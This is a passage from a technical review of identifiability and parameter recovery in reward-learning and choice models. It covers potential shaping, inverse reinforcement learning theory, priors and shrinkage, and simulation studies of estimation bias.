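Every learned value is then ρ times what it would otherwise be, so choices depend on βρ. (The paper gives the combination as a ratio, but its learning rule implies the product.) The learning rate α stays identifiable. Most studies set ρ to 1 for everybody, which assumes that a payout matters equally to all participants. If patients' fitted β is half that of healthy volunteers, they may choose less consistently, or they may care half as much about winning points. The quality of the fit can't distinguish these explanations,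 because every convention fits equally well.

van Maanen and Miletić show how conclusions can change with the convention. They simulated 20 people trying to detect a signal in noise, with a background factor that really did influence how much evidence each person required before reporting a signal. When they fixed the amount of noise, the analysis found this relationship. When they fixed the strength of the signal instead, the factor seemed to correlate most strongly with the noise. The two findings aren't contradictory, since each concerns a ratio of two parameters, but a reader who doesn't know the convention will misread them. Their advice is to report parameters with units, the way one gives a car's fuel efficiency in kilometers per liter.

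The objection matters most for comparisons between people or between conditions. Within one person, multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ratio of the taste weight to the health weight.

### Potential shaping

Sequences of choices add another ambiguity, which affects the pattern of the rewards as well as their size. Suppose a mouse is either in its nest or at a feeder, and at each step it chooses where to spend the next one. A step that ends at the feeder is worth 1, and one that ends in the nest is worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and β is 1. The mouse has the same options in both places, so only the immediate reward matters, and it chooses the feeder 73% of the time.

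Now give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With potentials of 0 for the nest and 10 for the feeder, the rewards change like this:

| Move | Original reward | Added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest to nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nest to feeder | 1 | +9 | 10 |
| Feeder to nest | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Feeder to feeder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

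The new rewards produce identical softmax choices, although they seem to describe quite a different animal, one that loves arriving at the feeder, hates leaving it and gets nothing from being there. Going to the feeder brings an extra 9 now, but the value of being there is 10 lower, which at a discount factor of 0.9 takes away exactly 9. The feeder's value has dropped from 13.13 to 3.13, while the nest's is still 13.13. From the nest, going to the feeder is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 3.13 = 12.82 and staying is worth 0.9 × 13.13 = 11.82, so the gap is still 1. In general, the change in rewards lowers the value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and softmax choices depend only on the differences between those values.

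Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this transformation, called potential shaping, in 1999. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. For example, a potential of −10 in both states adds 1 to the reward for each move.

Potential shaping can make a recovery plot look very poor or misleadingly reasonable. The new rewards in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the original ones, while the equivalent rewards with a potential of −10 at the feeder have a correlation of −0.62. The program could return either set, and both predict the mouse's choices perfectly.

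Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove just how much freedom there is. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, and pick any numbers v(s) as the values of the states. For a softmax chooser with known β, exactly one reward function produces both that behavior and those values:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

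So the behavior contains no direct information about the values of the states. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. But the choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behavior supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n rewards remain free. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with 10 states and 5 actions, which means 50 rewards and 40 independent probabilities. They gave the fitting program the exact choice probabilities, which ruled out sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. It reproduced the probabilities almost perfectly but did not recover the true rewards.

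Many reward models for behavior have a few weights instead of a separate reward for every move. If the mouse model has a single weight for steps that end at the feeder and β is fixed, the choices determine that weight, because no nonzero potential yields rewards of that form. This is an advantage of simple models, but it comes from the formula, which rules out the alternative rewards before the researcher sees any data.

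### Scoring a class of rewards

Many rewards fit the behavior equally well, so a check that compares the recovered reward with the generating one number by number can reject a good fit. The check has to compare classes of equivalent rewards, or the behavior that the rewards imply.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to do the former. They choose any fixed policy, meaning a rule for acting in each state, and compute the value V(s) of each state under it. They then replace each reward by its expected value, minus V(s), plus γV(s′). For a mouse that moves at random, the original rewards make both states worth 5, while the shaped ones make the nest worth 5 and the feeder −5. After the replacement, both sets of rewards give 0.5 for any move that ends at the feeder and −0.5 for any move that ends in the nest.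 Dividing each set by its overall size removes the scale, and the score is the distance between the results. They prove that this distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also limits how much someone could lose by maximizing the recovered reward instead of the true one, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

Normalizing before scoring hides some errors, though. If the researcher has fixed β at 1 and the program doubles every reward, the model will predict that the mouse chooses the feeder 88% of the time instead of 73%, but the normalized score will still be perfect. For someone who is nearly indifferent, the estimated weights are mostly noise, and dividing by their size makes that noise look like a full-sized preference.

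Making the weights add up to 1 can reverse their signs. Weights of −0.8 and −0.2 become 0.8 and 0.2, so a person who dislikes both taste and health looks like one who enjoys both. With only two weights, the recovered values will also have a correlation of −1 regardless of the task, because one is always 1 minus the other.

Normalized scores can also hide differences that appear only when conditions change. Suppose the mouse's discount factor falls to 0.5. The mouse still chooses the feeder 73% of the time with the original rewards, but 99.3% of the time with the shaped rewards, because the added terms no longer cancel and leave an extra (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for every step that ends at the feeder.

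A researcher who wants to predict behavior under new conditions should therefore score the reward on predictions under those conditions. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) develop this idea by defining a loss for each intended use of the reward. For planning in a new environment, the loss is how much less reward the chosen plan earns than the best one. They call the set of rewards compatible with the data the feasible set, and point out that existing methods mostly pick an arbitrary member and treat it as the truth. They propose choosing the plan whose worst loss over the whole set is smallest, and reporting that loss. If it is too large, the data don't support that use, however well the model fits. In a recovery check, the generating reward is known, so the researcher can calculate the actual loss as well as the worst case.

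### Observing a second environment

A researcher who could watch the mouse under both discount factors could use the same discrepancy between 73% and 99.3% to tell which rewards are right. Cao and colleagues prove that if two softmax choosers have the same rewards but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, their behavior together determines the rewards up to a constant. This works because a single set of choices mixes an action's immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the second set mixes them in different proportions. In their example with 10 states, the program recovered the rewards up to a constant from the choice probabilities for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25.

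"Sufficiently different" has a precise meaning. Suppose w and w̃ are functions that assign a number to each state, and that for every state and action

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

where the tildes mark the second environment. If this can only hold when at least one of the functions is constant, the pair of environments is good enough. Otherwise, some change to the rewards may look like potential shaping in both environments at once, and neither set of choices will expose it.

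*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces this definition with a condition that a computer can check, on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. The paper shows that two discount factors in a single environment are enough only if the available actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The mouse's actions do, since it can always go to either place.

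Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather, no number of observed choosers will identify the full reward function. A pedestrian may enjoy sunshine, but the sun shines whether she crosses or waits, so her choices don't reveal that she enjoys it. Rolland and colleagues note that such variables are common in economics and finance. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how the pedestrian weighs speed against safety and is willing to leave the weather out of the reward formula.

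The theorem is hard to apply to real people or animals because a researcher can't set someone's discount factor. Using two people with different discount factors means assuming that they share the same rewards, which is often the thing in question. Changing the environment seems more practical. For instance, the experimenter could fit the feeder with a door that sometimes sticks, provided the mouse learns how often it sticks and the mouse's rewards stay the same.

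Cao and colleagues show that a deadline can also help. If the rewards don't change over time and the value of each final state is known, choices made at different distances from the deadline can determine the rewards up to a constant. At the last step there is no unknown future, so choices reveal how the immediate rewards of the actions in each state differ. Earlier choices then let the researcher compare rewards between states. The method requires an environment with enough different routes. It also requires separate choice probabilities for each amount of time remaining, and estimating these takes a lot of data.

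### Different assumptions about the chooser

The ambiguity of the reward depends on the assumption about how the chooser acts. Skalse and Abate compare three standard assumptions: softmax choice with the smoothed maximum described earlier, softmax choice with the ordinary maximum, and perfect optimality. In both softmax versions, with β known, the choices determine the reward up to potential shaping and, when an action has several possible outcomes, changes to their rewards that leave the average the same. Suppose that stepping into the road leads to a safe crossing four times in five and a collision one time in five. Adding 1 to the reward for a safe crossing and subtracting 4 from the reward for a collision leaves the average unchanged, so the pedestrian acts as before. In a recovery plot, the error in the collision reward would be −4 times the error in the safe-crossing reward. At a busier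 crossing where half of all attempts end in a collision, the same change makes stepping out worth 1.5 less. If a model has one collision weight for all crossings, this variation in risk can identify that weight.

If the chooser is perfectly optimal, much more about the rewards remains undetermined. Somebody who always takes the chocolate bar over the apple may value it slightly more or a hundred times more. With softmax choices, they sometimes take the apple, and how often they do so shows how large the difference is. A moderate amount of inconsistency therefore makes rewards easier to recover, which fits the slot-machine example, where high values of β are hard to estimate.

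Skalse and Abate consider the ambiguity of the softmax models harmless for predicting behavior in the same environment with the same discount factor. But if either the discount factor or the transition probabilities change at all, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behavior are as far apart as their distance measure allows. In the mouse example, even a small change can have a large effect. When the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, a potential of 10 at the feeder adds only 0.1 to the reward for going there, but a potential of 1,000 adds 10 and a potential of −1,000 subtracts 10. All three potentials give rewards that fit the old behavior perfectly. This is the worst case over all possible rewards, and restricting the reward to a formula with a few weights, or limiting how large it can be, excludes most of these extremes.

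People may not discount the future by a constant factor. In experiments, their discounting is often closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away gets a weight of 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Before the purchase, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

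Such a person's behavior depends on whether they foresee the change. A naive planner buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one anticipates this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate show that, for softmax versions of both types, behavior determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping in problems that always end within a limited number of steps. The modified form has no simple formula, but one can calculate the new rewards by working backward from the end.

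They also show that the reward inferred from a hyperbolic discounter is generally too ambiguous to identify what would be best for that person under exponential discounting. This result requires only that the two kinds of discounting give different weights to the next step and that the chooser's actions have some influence on what happens. So a researcher who wants to correct for someone's impatience and recommend what they would choose with more consistent preferences needs more than that person's behavior in a single environment.

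### What people want and how they choose

So far, we have assumed that the researcher knows the rule that turns rewards into choices, except possibly the value of β. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann analyzed the case where she must learn both the reward and this rule, which they call the planner, from the same behavior.

Different rewards can explain the same choices. Suppose someone takes a chocolate bar over an apple 73% of the time. They may value the bar 1 point more and have a β of 1. But someone who values the apple 1 point more and has a β of −1, and so tends to pick what they like less, would behave identically because the two minus signs cancel. Someone with no preference but a habit of taking the bar 73% of the time would also behave identically. Observing more choices doesn't help, because for any reward there is a planner that turns it into the observed behavior.

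According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner will always have degenerate solutions available, even if it favors the simplest combination of reward and planner. The example suggests why, since reversing both signs makes the explanation hardly any longer, and a planner that ignores rewards and just describes the behavior may be as simple as any other.

If a fitting program allows negative values of β, this ambiguity makes the points in a recovery plot form an X, with some recovered weights on the diagonal and others on its mirror image. The correlation between true and recovered weights can be near zero even though every fit is perfect. Researchers normally avoid this by requiring β to be positive. This is a reasonable assumption about people choosing between snacks, but no amount of choice data could establish it.

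Milder versions of the problem are harder to dismiss. Someone may choose a chocolate bar over an apple because they love chocolate, or because they can't resist it and wish they had taken the apple. Asking people how they weigh their options, as Morris and colleagues did, may help distinguish these explanations, but only with an assumption about how the answers relate to what people value.

### The curvature of the likelihood

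The curvature of the log-likelihood around its peak measures practical identifiability. The more steeply the log-likelihood falls as a parameter moves away from its best value, the more precisely the data determine that parameter. If the log-likelihood is almost flat, very different values fit about equally well. For large samples, the standard error of a single parameter is about 1 divided by the square root of the curvature.

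With several parameters, the curvature of the likelihood depends on the direction. Suppose a person makes 300 food choices, the differences in taste and in health each have a standard deviation of 1, and P(1 − P) averages 0.2 regardless of those differences. If taste and health are uncorrelated across the pairs of foods, each weight has a standard error of about 0.13. If the tastier food is usually also the healthier one, with a correlation of 0.95, the standard error rises to 0.41, and it would take about 3,100 choices to bring it back to 0.13. The sum of the two weights is still well determined, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the likelihood. At a correlation of 1, this change has no effect on the likelihood.

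The correlation of 0.95 causes a failure of practical identifiability, and the correlation of 1 causes a failure of structural identifiability. A recovery plot with 300 choices may show widely scattered weights in both cases, but the scatter shrinks as the number of choices grows only when the correlation is 0.95.

The theorem about two discount factors has the same practical limit. Cao and colleagues point out that its usefulness depends on whether its equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the choice probabilities don't become large errors in the rewards. Suppose the researcher knows exactly how the mouse behaves at a discount factor of 0.9. She then observes 500 choices from one state at a second discount factor, which gives the log-odds of choosing the feeder a standard error of about 0.1. If the second discount factor is 0.5, the standard error of the feeder's potential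 is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the second discount factor is 0.89, the experiment still identifies the rewards in theory, but the standard error is 0.1/0.01, or 10, which is larger than any of the original rewards and makes the experiment useless in practice.

Curvature describes the likelihood only near one peak, so it doesn't show that reversing the signs of β and all the weights gives a second peak of exactly the same height.

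### Stability that comes from the prior

A prior can make a parameter look well determined when the data contain no information about it. In the earlier case where the tastier food is always healthier by the same margin, choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. Researchers commonly add a regularizer when fitting, a small penalty on large weights that has much the same effect as a prior centered on zero. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the penalized fit returns about 0.5 and 0.5, the pair with the smallest sum of squares among those that add up to 1. It does so from every starting point and for every simulated dataset, apart from small errors in the sum. The estimates look stable, but the equal split comes entirely from the penalty. If the researcher happened to simulate from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, recovery would look perfect.

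Rolland and colleagues list many inverse reinforcement learning methods that use a rule of this kind, such as the largest margin or the greatest randomness, to choose one reward from the feasible set. None of these rules guarantees that the chosen reward is the true one.

Even a correlation across many simulated people can be misleading. Suppose β and the subjective worth ρ of a payout vary independently, with equal spreads on a logarithmic scale, and there are enough data to determine their product exactly. A Bayesian fit with matching priors splits each person's deviation in the log of the product equally between β and ρ. The correlation between generating and recovered values is then 0.71 for both, even though the choices can't separate them. By the standards quoted earlier for the pain study, that counts as fair recovery. If the standard deviation is instead 0.5 for β and 0.2 for ρ, the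 correlation for β rises to 0.93, which counts as excellent. That result depends on the assumption that people differ little in how much they care about payouts.

This is a problem for one remedy that van Maanen and Miletić suggest, which is to fix the scale only for the group and let a hierarchical model estimate how individuals vary around it. That is more realistic than giving everybody the same ρ. But if the choices determine only the product βρ, the split of each person's deviation between β and ρ depends on the assumed spreads.

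Adding data helps expose the problem, because the posterior of an identifiable parameter should become about a third as wide with ten times as many choices. In the example with equal spreads, the posterior for log β never becomes narrower than 71% of the prior's width, however many choices the simulated person makes. Changing the prior is another good test, since an estimate that moves with the prior even in a very large dataset comes from the prior.

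### Proof and simulation

A researcher can show that a model is not identifiable by finding two sets of parameter values that give the same probability to every possible choice in the task. She can calculate these probabilities without simulating any choices, although it takes algebra to be sure that they are exactly equal and not just very close. Refitting one large dataset from many starting points is a good way to find candidates. Equally good fits with different parameter values are a warning that the model may not be identifiable, as in the example with 10 states.

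Poor recovery alone does not prove that a parameter is unidentifiable, since too few trials or a faulty fitting procedure can also cause it. Repeating the check with more simulated trials helps distinguish these causes. If quadrupling the trials halves the errors, the parameter is probably identifiable and the experiment was too small. If the errors stop shrinking, the model's structure may make the parameter unidentifiable, but a faulty fitting procedure can produce the same result.

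Good recovery is evidence of identifiability only for the generating values tested and under the assumptions built into the simulation. If every simulated person has a ρ of 1 and the fit also sets ρ to 1, the fit may recover β almost perfectly. This shows that fixing ρ makes β estimable, but it can't show that real people share the same ρ.

Establishing identifiability across all parameter values requires a mathematical argument, such as the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. They warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors, so when the transition probabilities are estimated, a little noise can make an environment that leaves the rewards ambiguous appear to identify them. In a laboratory task, however, the experimenter usually sets the transition probabilities and knows them exactly. She can then check the condition for assumed discount factors before testing any participants,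 and change the task if the condition fails.

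## Simulation experiments on estimation error and bias

Even when a model is identifiable, a few hundred choices may give poor estimates. Researchers measure how poor by repeating recovery checks while varying the task, the number of trials or the estimator.

### A bandit whose payouts drift

Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems*, simulated players who choose among four slot machines with slowly drifting payouts. Each player uses a Kalman filter to estimate every machine's expected payout and how uncertain that estimate is. Three parameters turn these estimates into choices. The exploration bonus adds points to a machine in proportion to the player's uncertainty about it, the perseveration bonus adds points to the machine chosen last, and β sets how consistently the player chooses the machine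 with the highest total.

With 125 players and 300 trials each, the correlations between generating and recovered values were 0.91 for β, 0.95 for the exploration bonus and 0.93 for the perseveration bonus. Danwitz and colleagues then varied the number of trials, with 64 players each time:

| Trials | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
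| Exploration bonus | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Perseveration bonus | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A correlation near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 64 players, so the small dips along the way are probably chance.

These figures also limit how reliable the measurements can be. Danwitz and colleagues point out that the correlation between estimates from two sessions with the same people can't exceed the recovery correlation. If the errors in the two sessions are independent, the limit is the square of the recovery correlation, because both estimates contain error. For the exploration bonus, the squared limit is 0.67 with 100 trials and 0.88 with 500, even if the trait never changes.

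The task suits the model well. The simulated β averaged 0.23 per point, so a machine that leads another by ten points is about ten times as likely to be chosen. Choices are therefore neither random nor fully predictable. The simulated players also knew exactly how the payouts drift, and the fit assumed they did. When Danwitz and colleagues also tried to estimate the players' beliefs about the drift, the fits for more than one player failed to converge.

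### Trade-offs that come from the form of the model

In the simple learning model from the slot-machine example, a player who starts with values of zero and wins once then values that machine at α, the learning rate. The log-odds of choosing it over an untried machine are α × β, so a player with α = 0.2 and β = 5 and a player with α = 0.5 and β = 2 both have log-odds of 1. After ten wins in a row, their log-odds differ, at 4.5 and 2.0, but if the task produces few long runs of wins, the fit will not reliably distinguish the two players.

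*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports a severe case of bias in a model with a learning rate and a parameter for decision noise. The average estimates of the learning rate were about right for true values between 0.1 and 0.3, provided the noise was low or moderate. For true values above 0.5, the average estimates hardly changed with the true learning rate and depended mostly on the noise. The noise estimates had almost no bias. Anyone comparing two groups with this model could therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in learning rate.

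Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that such trade-offs are especially likely when a model combines a formula for subjective value with a probabilistic choice rule. Nearly every reward model has this structure. They found strong correlations between the parameters of the two parts in prominent models of risky choice, categorization and memory. In their simulations, these correlations made it harder to detect differences between groups or associations between a parameter and an outside variable.

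Risky choice shows how this happens. Suppose a person values an amount of money x at x raised to a power, and chooses between a sure amount and a 50% chance of €100. They are indifferent when the sure amount is €42 if the exponent is 0.8, and €46 if it is 0.9. But near indifference, each extra euro in the sure amount changes the difference in value 1.6 times as much with the higher exponent. A fit that puts the exponent 0.1 too high can therefore compensate by putting β 38% too low, and the error is then detectable only from the four-euro shift in the point of indifference.

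Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found that changing the error part of the model reduces the problem. One way is to let the person's parameters vary from trial to trial. Another is to use a constant error, where the person takes the better option except on a fixed share of trials. With a constant error, the size of the value difference no longer affects how often the person errs, so β has nothing to trade off against. Hunt (2020), in a thesis on learning models, also found that a constant-error rule improved recovery in simulated data, where different parameter values had often produced the same sequences of actions under the softmax rule in short, simple tasks.

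### Rewards too weak to affect choices

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026) shows that a constant error is harmful. In the first of its two synthetic tasks, simulated players face a four-armed restless bandit. They score each arm by combining what they have learned about payouts with a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice, and a reward weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two. Players choose the arm with the highest combined score on 90% of trials and pick at random on the rest.

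Xie fitted the correct model to the first 150 choices of 250 players at each of seven reward weights, using the true noise level. At low weights, recovery of both the reward weight and the learning rate could still be poor. According to the formula, a player who likes to repeat and has a reward weight of 0.1 will deliberately switch only if another machine seems about 133 points better, but payouts never exceed 100. Such a player makes the same choices whatever the learning rate, so no estimator can recover the learning rate from them. The difference needed to switch falls to 35 points at a weight of 0.3 and about 6 at 0.7.

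The reward weights that fitted nearly as well as the best one spanned 0.44 on average when the true weight was 0.1, but only 0.07 when it was 1. Between 85% and 97% of the players had several exactly tied best fits. Ties occur because a small change to a parameter usually leaves the same machine ranked first, which under a constant error rate leaves every choice probability unchanged. With softmax, the same change would alter the probabilities slightly and could break the tie. A constant error rate therefore removes one kind of ambiguity but discards the information in how often people make small and large mistakes.

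In the second task, players search a 5 × 5 grid where neighboring squares have similar payouts. In a pilot with ten players per reward weight, model comparison picked a model with no reward learning for six of the ten players whose weight was 0.1.

Xie mainly tested whether a model that predicts choices well also responds to rewards as the real chooser does. Xie replaced each player's past payouts with another player's, left the choices unchanged, and recorded how the predictions of the next choice changed. In the restless bandit with a reward weight of 1, a fine-tuned language model predicted the original choices better than a simple learning model, with an average loss of 0.39 against 0.56 (lower is better, and random guessing scores 1.39). But replacing the payouts raised the language model's loss by only 0.19, compared with 2.07 for the true generating model. The simple model's probabilities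 changed more like those of the true model. In the grid task, the language model did better than the simple one on both measures, so better prediction doesn't always mean less realistic responses to rewards.

This is further reason to score a recovery check on predictions under new conditions. In the grid task with a reward weight of 1, replacing the payouts increased loss almost as much for the fitted version of the correct model (1.44) as for the version with the true parameters (1.50).

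### More diagnostic choices and response times

As in the slot-machine example, near-certain choices carry little information. For a softmax choice between two options, the information about β is proportional to Δ²P(1 − P), where Δ is the difference in value and P is the probability of taking the better option. For a given β, this information is greatest when β × Δ is about 2.4, at which point the person takes the better option 92% of the time. For a person with a β of 6, a pair of foods that differ in value by 0.4 is about five times as informative as a pair that differ by 1.

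Choosing better pairs can therefore improve the estimate of β more than running a longer experiment. But the researcher doesn't know β in advance. She can include a wide range of differences, which wastes some of each participant's trials, or choose each pair based on the participant's earlier answers. The second approach is more efficient, but it relies on the model during data collection, and participants no longer all see the same pairs.

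Fitting response times along with choices can improve parameter recovery. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (2019) examines a task in which each first choice usually leads to a particular second screen, where another choice may earn a reward. A weight in the model describes how much the person uses these links to plan ahead, rather than repeating first choices that led to a reward. Fitting choices alone gave a correlation between true and recovered weights of 0.61 with 200 trials, 0.69 with 500, 0.82 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 5,000. Fitting choices and response times together gave a correlation of 0.90 with 200 trials.

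Response times help because people tend to take longer over close decisions. Even when a choice is predictable, its speed indicates how large the difference in value was. *Improving the reliability* used a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) also found better recovery with a joint model of choices and response times, although it had more parameters than the model of choices alone. But the researcher needs to account correctly for what makes people slow. If someone pauses because of a noise in the corridor, the model will infer too small a difference in value.

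### Errors from the search

Some errors come from the fitting program. A common search method, Nelder–Mead, compares the fit at several nearby points and keeps moving toward better ones. With two parameters, the points form a triangle, which *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* describes as tumbling down a surface until it rests in a valley. That valley may not be the deepest one, where the fit is best, so researchers use computing time to repeat the search from several starting points.

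*Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies* describes fitting a model from 40 starting points for each possible working memory capacity. The researchers kept one learning rate below 0.3 because higher values would be hard to tell apart from a second learning rate in the model. Earlier experiments supported this limit, but it meant the fit could never give the right estimate for a person whose true rate was 0.4.

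Bounds also bias estimates near them. Suppose a person's true β is 9, the estimate has a standard error of 3, and the program caps estimates at 10. About 37% of the estimates will then land on the bound, and the average estimate will be 8.2. Near a lower bound, the bias is upward. Both biases make people at the extremes look more alike than they are.

*Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) avoids poor local optima in part by solving a simpler, convex problem, where every local optimum is global. In two-armed bandits, the method recovers the learned values of the options about as accurately as competing methods, with much less computation. This is enough for researchers who only need those values, for instance to compare them with brain activity. Recovering the learning rate and β requires a second search, which may again have several local optima.

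### Neural networks as estimators

A neural network can estimate the parameters without a search. In *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* (2024), Rmus, Pan and colleagues simulated 30,000 players with known parameters, trained a network to estimate those parameters from the players' choices and payouts, and tested it on 3,000 new players. In one task, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The players' model had four parameters: β, a tendency to repeat choices, and two learning rates, for outcomes better and worse than expected.

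| Parameter | Maximum likelihood with a prior | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Learning rate, worse than expected | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Tendency to repeat | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Learning rate, better than expected | 0.53 | 0.52 |

(The figures are rank correlations between true and recovered values.)

The two methods perform equally well overall and fail on the same parameter. Their estimates of that parameter agree more closely with each other than with the true values. Rmus and colleagues conclude from this that the failure comes mainly from the model and the data, and that a better estimator won't fix it.

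The likely reason is that good outcomes are seldom surprising. If a player values the better option at 0.9, a payout raises this to 0.95 with a learning rate of 0.5 and to 1 with a learning rate of 1, which makes little difference to the next choice. A missing payout lowers it to 0.45 or 0. Results from real people fit this pattern. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, participants did a similar reversal task twice, and the learning rate from gains had a correlation between sessions of −0.15 to 0.12 across all the models and estimators used.

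Most of the network's advantage over plain maximum likelihood seems to come from prior knowledge. Across four models, the average squared error on a normalized scale was 0.67 for maximum likelihood, 0.35 for maximum likelihood with a prior, and 0.32 for the network. The prior was the true distribution of the simulated parameters, which researchers don't have for real people. The network had a similar benefit because its training set acts as a prior. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to return the average of all the parameter values that could have produced the choices, weighted by how common they were in training. When Rmus and colleagues trained a network on a narrow range of values, it made large errors outside that range. Training on a wider range, with most examples drawn from the plausible part, gave the best compromise.

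Networks are more useful where the likelihood is too hard to compute. Rmus and colleagues simulated players who drift in and out of attention and learn nothing while distracted. Computing the likelihood of their choices would mean summing over every possible sequence of attentive and distracted trials, and the number of sequences doubles with each trial. The standard alternative is to keep the simulated datasets whose summary statistics resemble those of the real data. Its estimates correlated with the true values at 0.72 for β, 0.83 for the learning rate and 0.50 for the typical length of an attention spell. The network's correlations were 0.91, 0.95 and 0.81.

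*Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural network with Nelder–Mead on ten datasets from people and animals. The two methods fitted the choices almost equally well but gave substantially different parameter estimates, which the researchers call parameter ambiguity. In tests with known parameters, the neural network recovered them better when data were scarce.

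This is compatible with the findings of Rmus and colleagues, whose network agreed closely with a conventional method, because that method had an excellent prior. Researchers often use Nelder–Mead on the likelihood alone, however. If the likelihood is nearly flat, such a search can stop almost anywhere along it, while a prior or a training set favors plausible values. A researcher who wants to know whether she needs a network should first compare it with a conventional method that uses a well-chosen prior.

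### Pooling and shrinkage

A hierarchical model learns its prior from the group. Take a group whose average β is 1.5, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 between people and a standard error s of 0.58 for each person's estimate, as with 20 food choices. The model multiplies each person's distance from the group average by

σ²/(σ² + s²) ≈ 0.43

Someone with a true β of 2.5 will then get an estimate of 1.93 on average, which is a large bias. The typical error across the group still falls from 0.58 to 0.38, because most people's true β is closer to the average and the estimates scatter less. Estimates get worse only for the roughly 7% of people whose true β is more than 0.91 from the average.

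The recovery correlation stays at 0.65, so it doesn't reflect the bias or the improvement. Pooling raises the correlation mainly when some people's data are much weaker than others', because the model pulls their estimates more strongly toward the group average. This may be why pooling helps so much with real data, where maximum likelihood can return extreme values for a few participants. In the test–retest study, the correlation between sessions for the inverse temperature was about 0.01 with maximum likelihood, 0.53 with a prior and 0.61 with a hierarchical model.

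Shrinkage can also produce false findings. Suppose a researcher fits one hierarchical model to 30 patients and another to 30 healthy volunteers, then compares the individual estimates with a t-test. Shrinkage has pulled each estimate toward its own group's average, reducing the spread within groups to 43% of its original size but leaving the difference between the averages unchanged. If the groups don't differ, the t-test will be significant about 40% of the time instead of 5%. It is better to compare the group averages within the hierarchical model, which takes their uncertainty into account.

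### Subtracting the bias

Correcting bias with the parametric bootstrap, as described earlier, requires no new data, but it usually costs hundreds of extra fits per participant.

The correction works worst where the bias is largest. If a person takes the chocolate bar 19 times out of 20, the estimate of β is 2.94. But in 36% of datasets simulated from that value, the person takes the bar every time and the estimate runs to the program's upper bound, so the size of the correction depends on that bound. The half-count correction is easier and safer in this case.

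Correcting estimates for bias cannot restore information they have lost. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, true learning rates above 0.5 all led to about the same average estimate, so simulating from that estimate cannot show which of those rates was the person's true one.

### A few random choices among the real ones

So far, every simulated choice has followed the fitted model. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, replaced up to 25% of the choices with coin flips to mimic brief lapses of attention. In their learning task, which has 180 trials, players learn when to press a button and when to hold back. In their discounting task, which has 60, players choose between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. For each task, the researchers simulated 200 people 100 times and averaged the correlations.

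| Random choices | Learning task: learning rate | Learning task: β | Learning task: β, robust fit | Discounting task: discount rate | Discounting task: β | Discounting task: β, robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 15% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
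| 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

(Columns without "robust fit" use maximum likelihood.)

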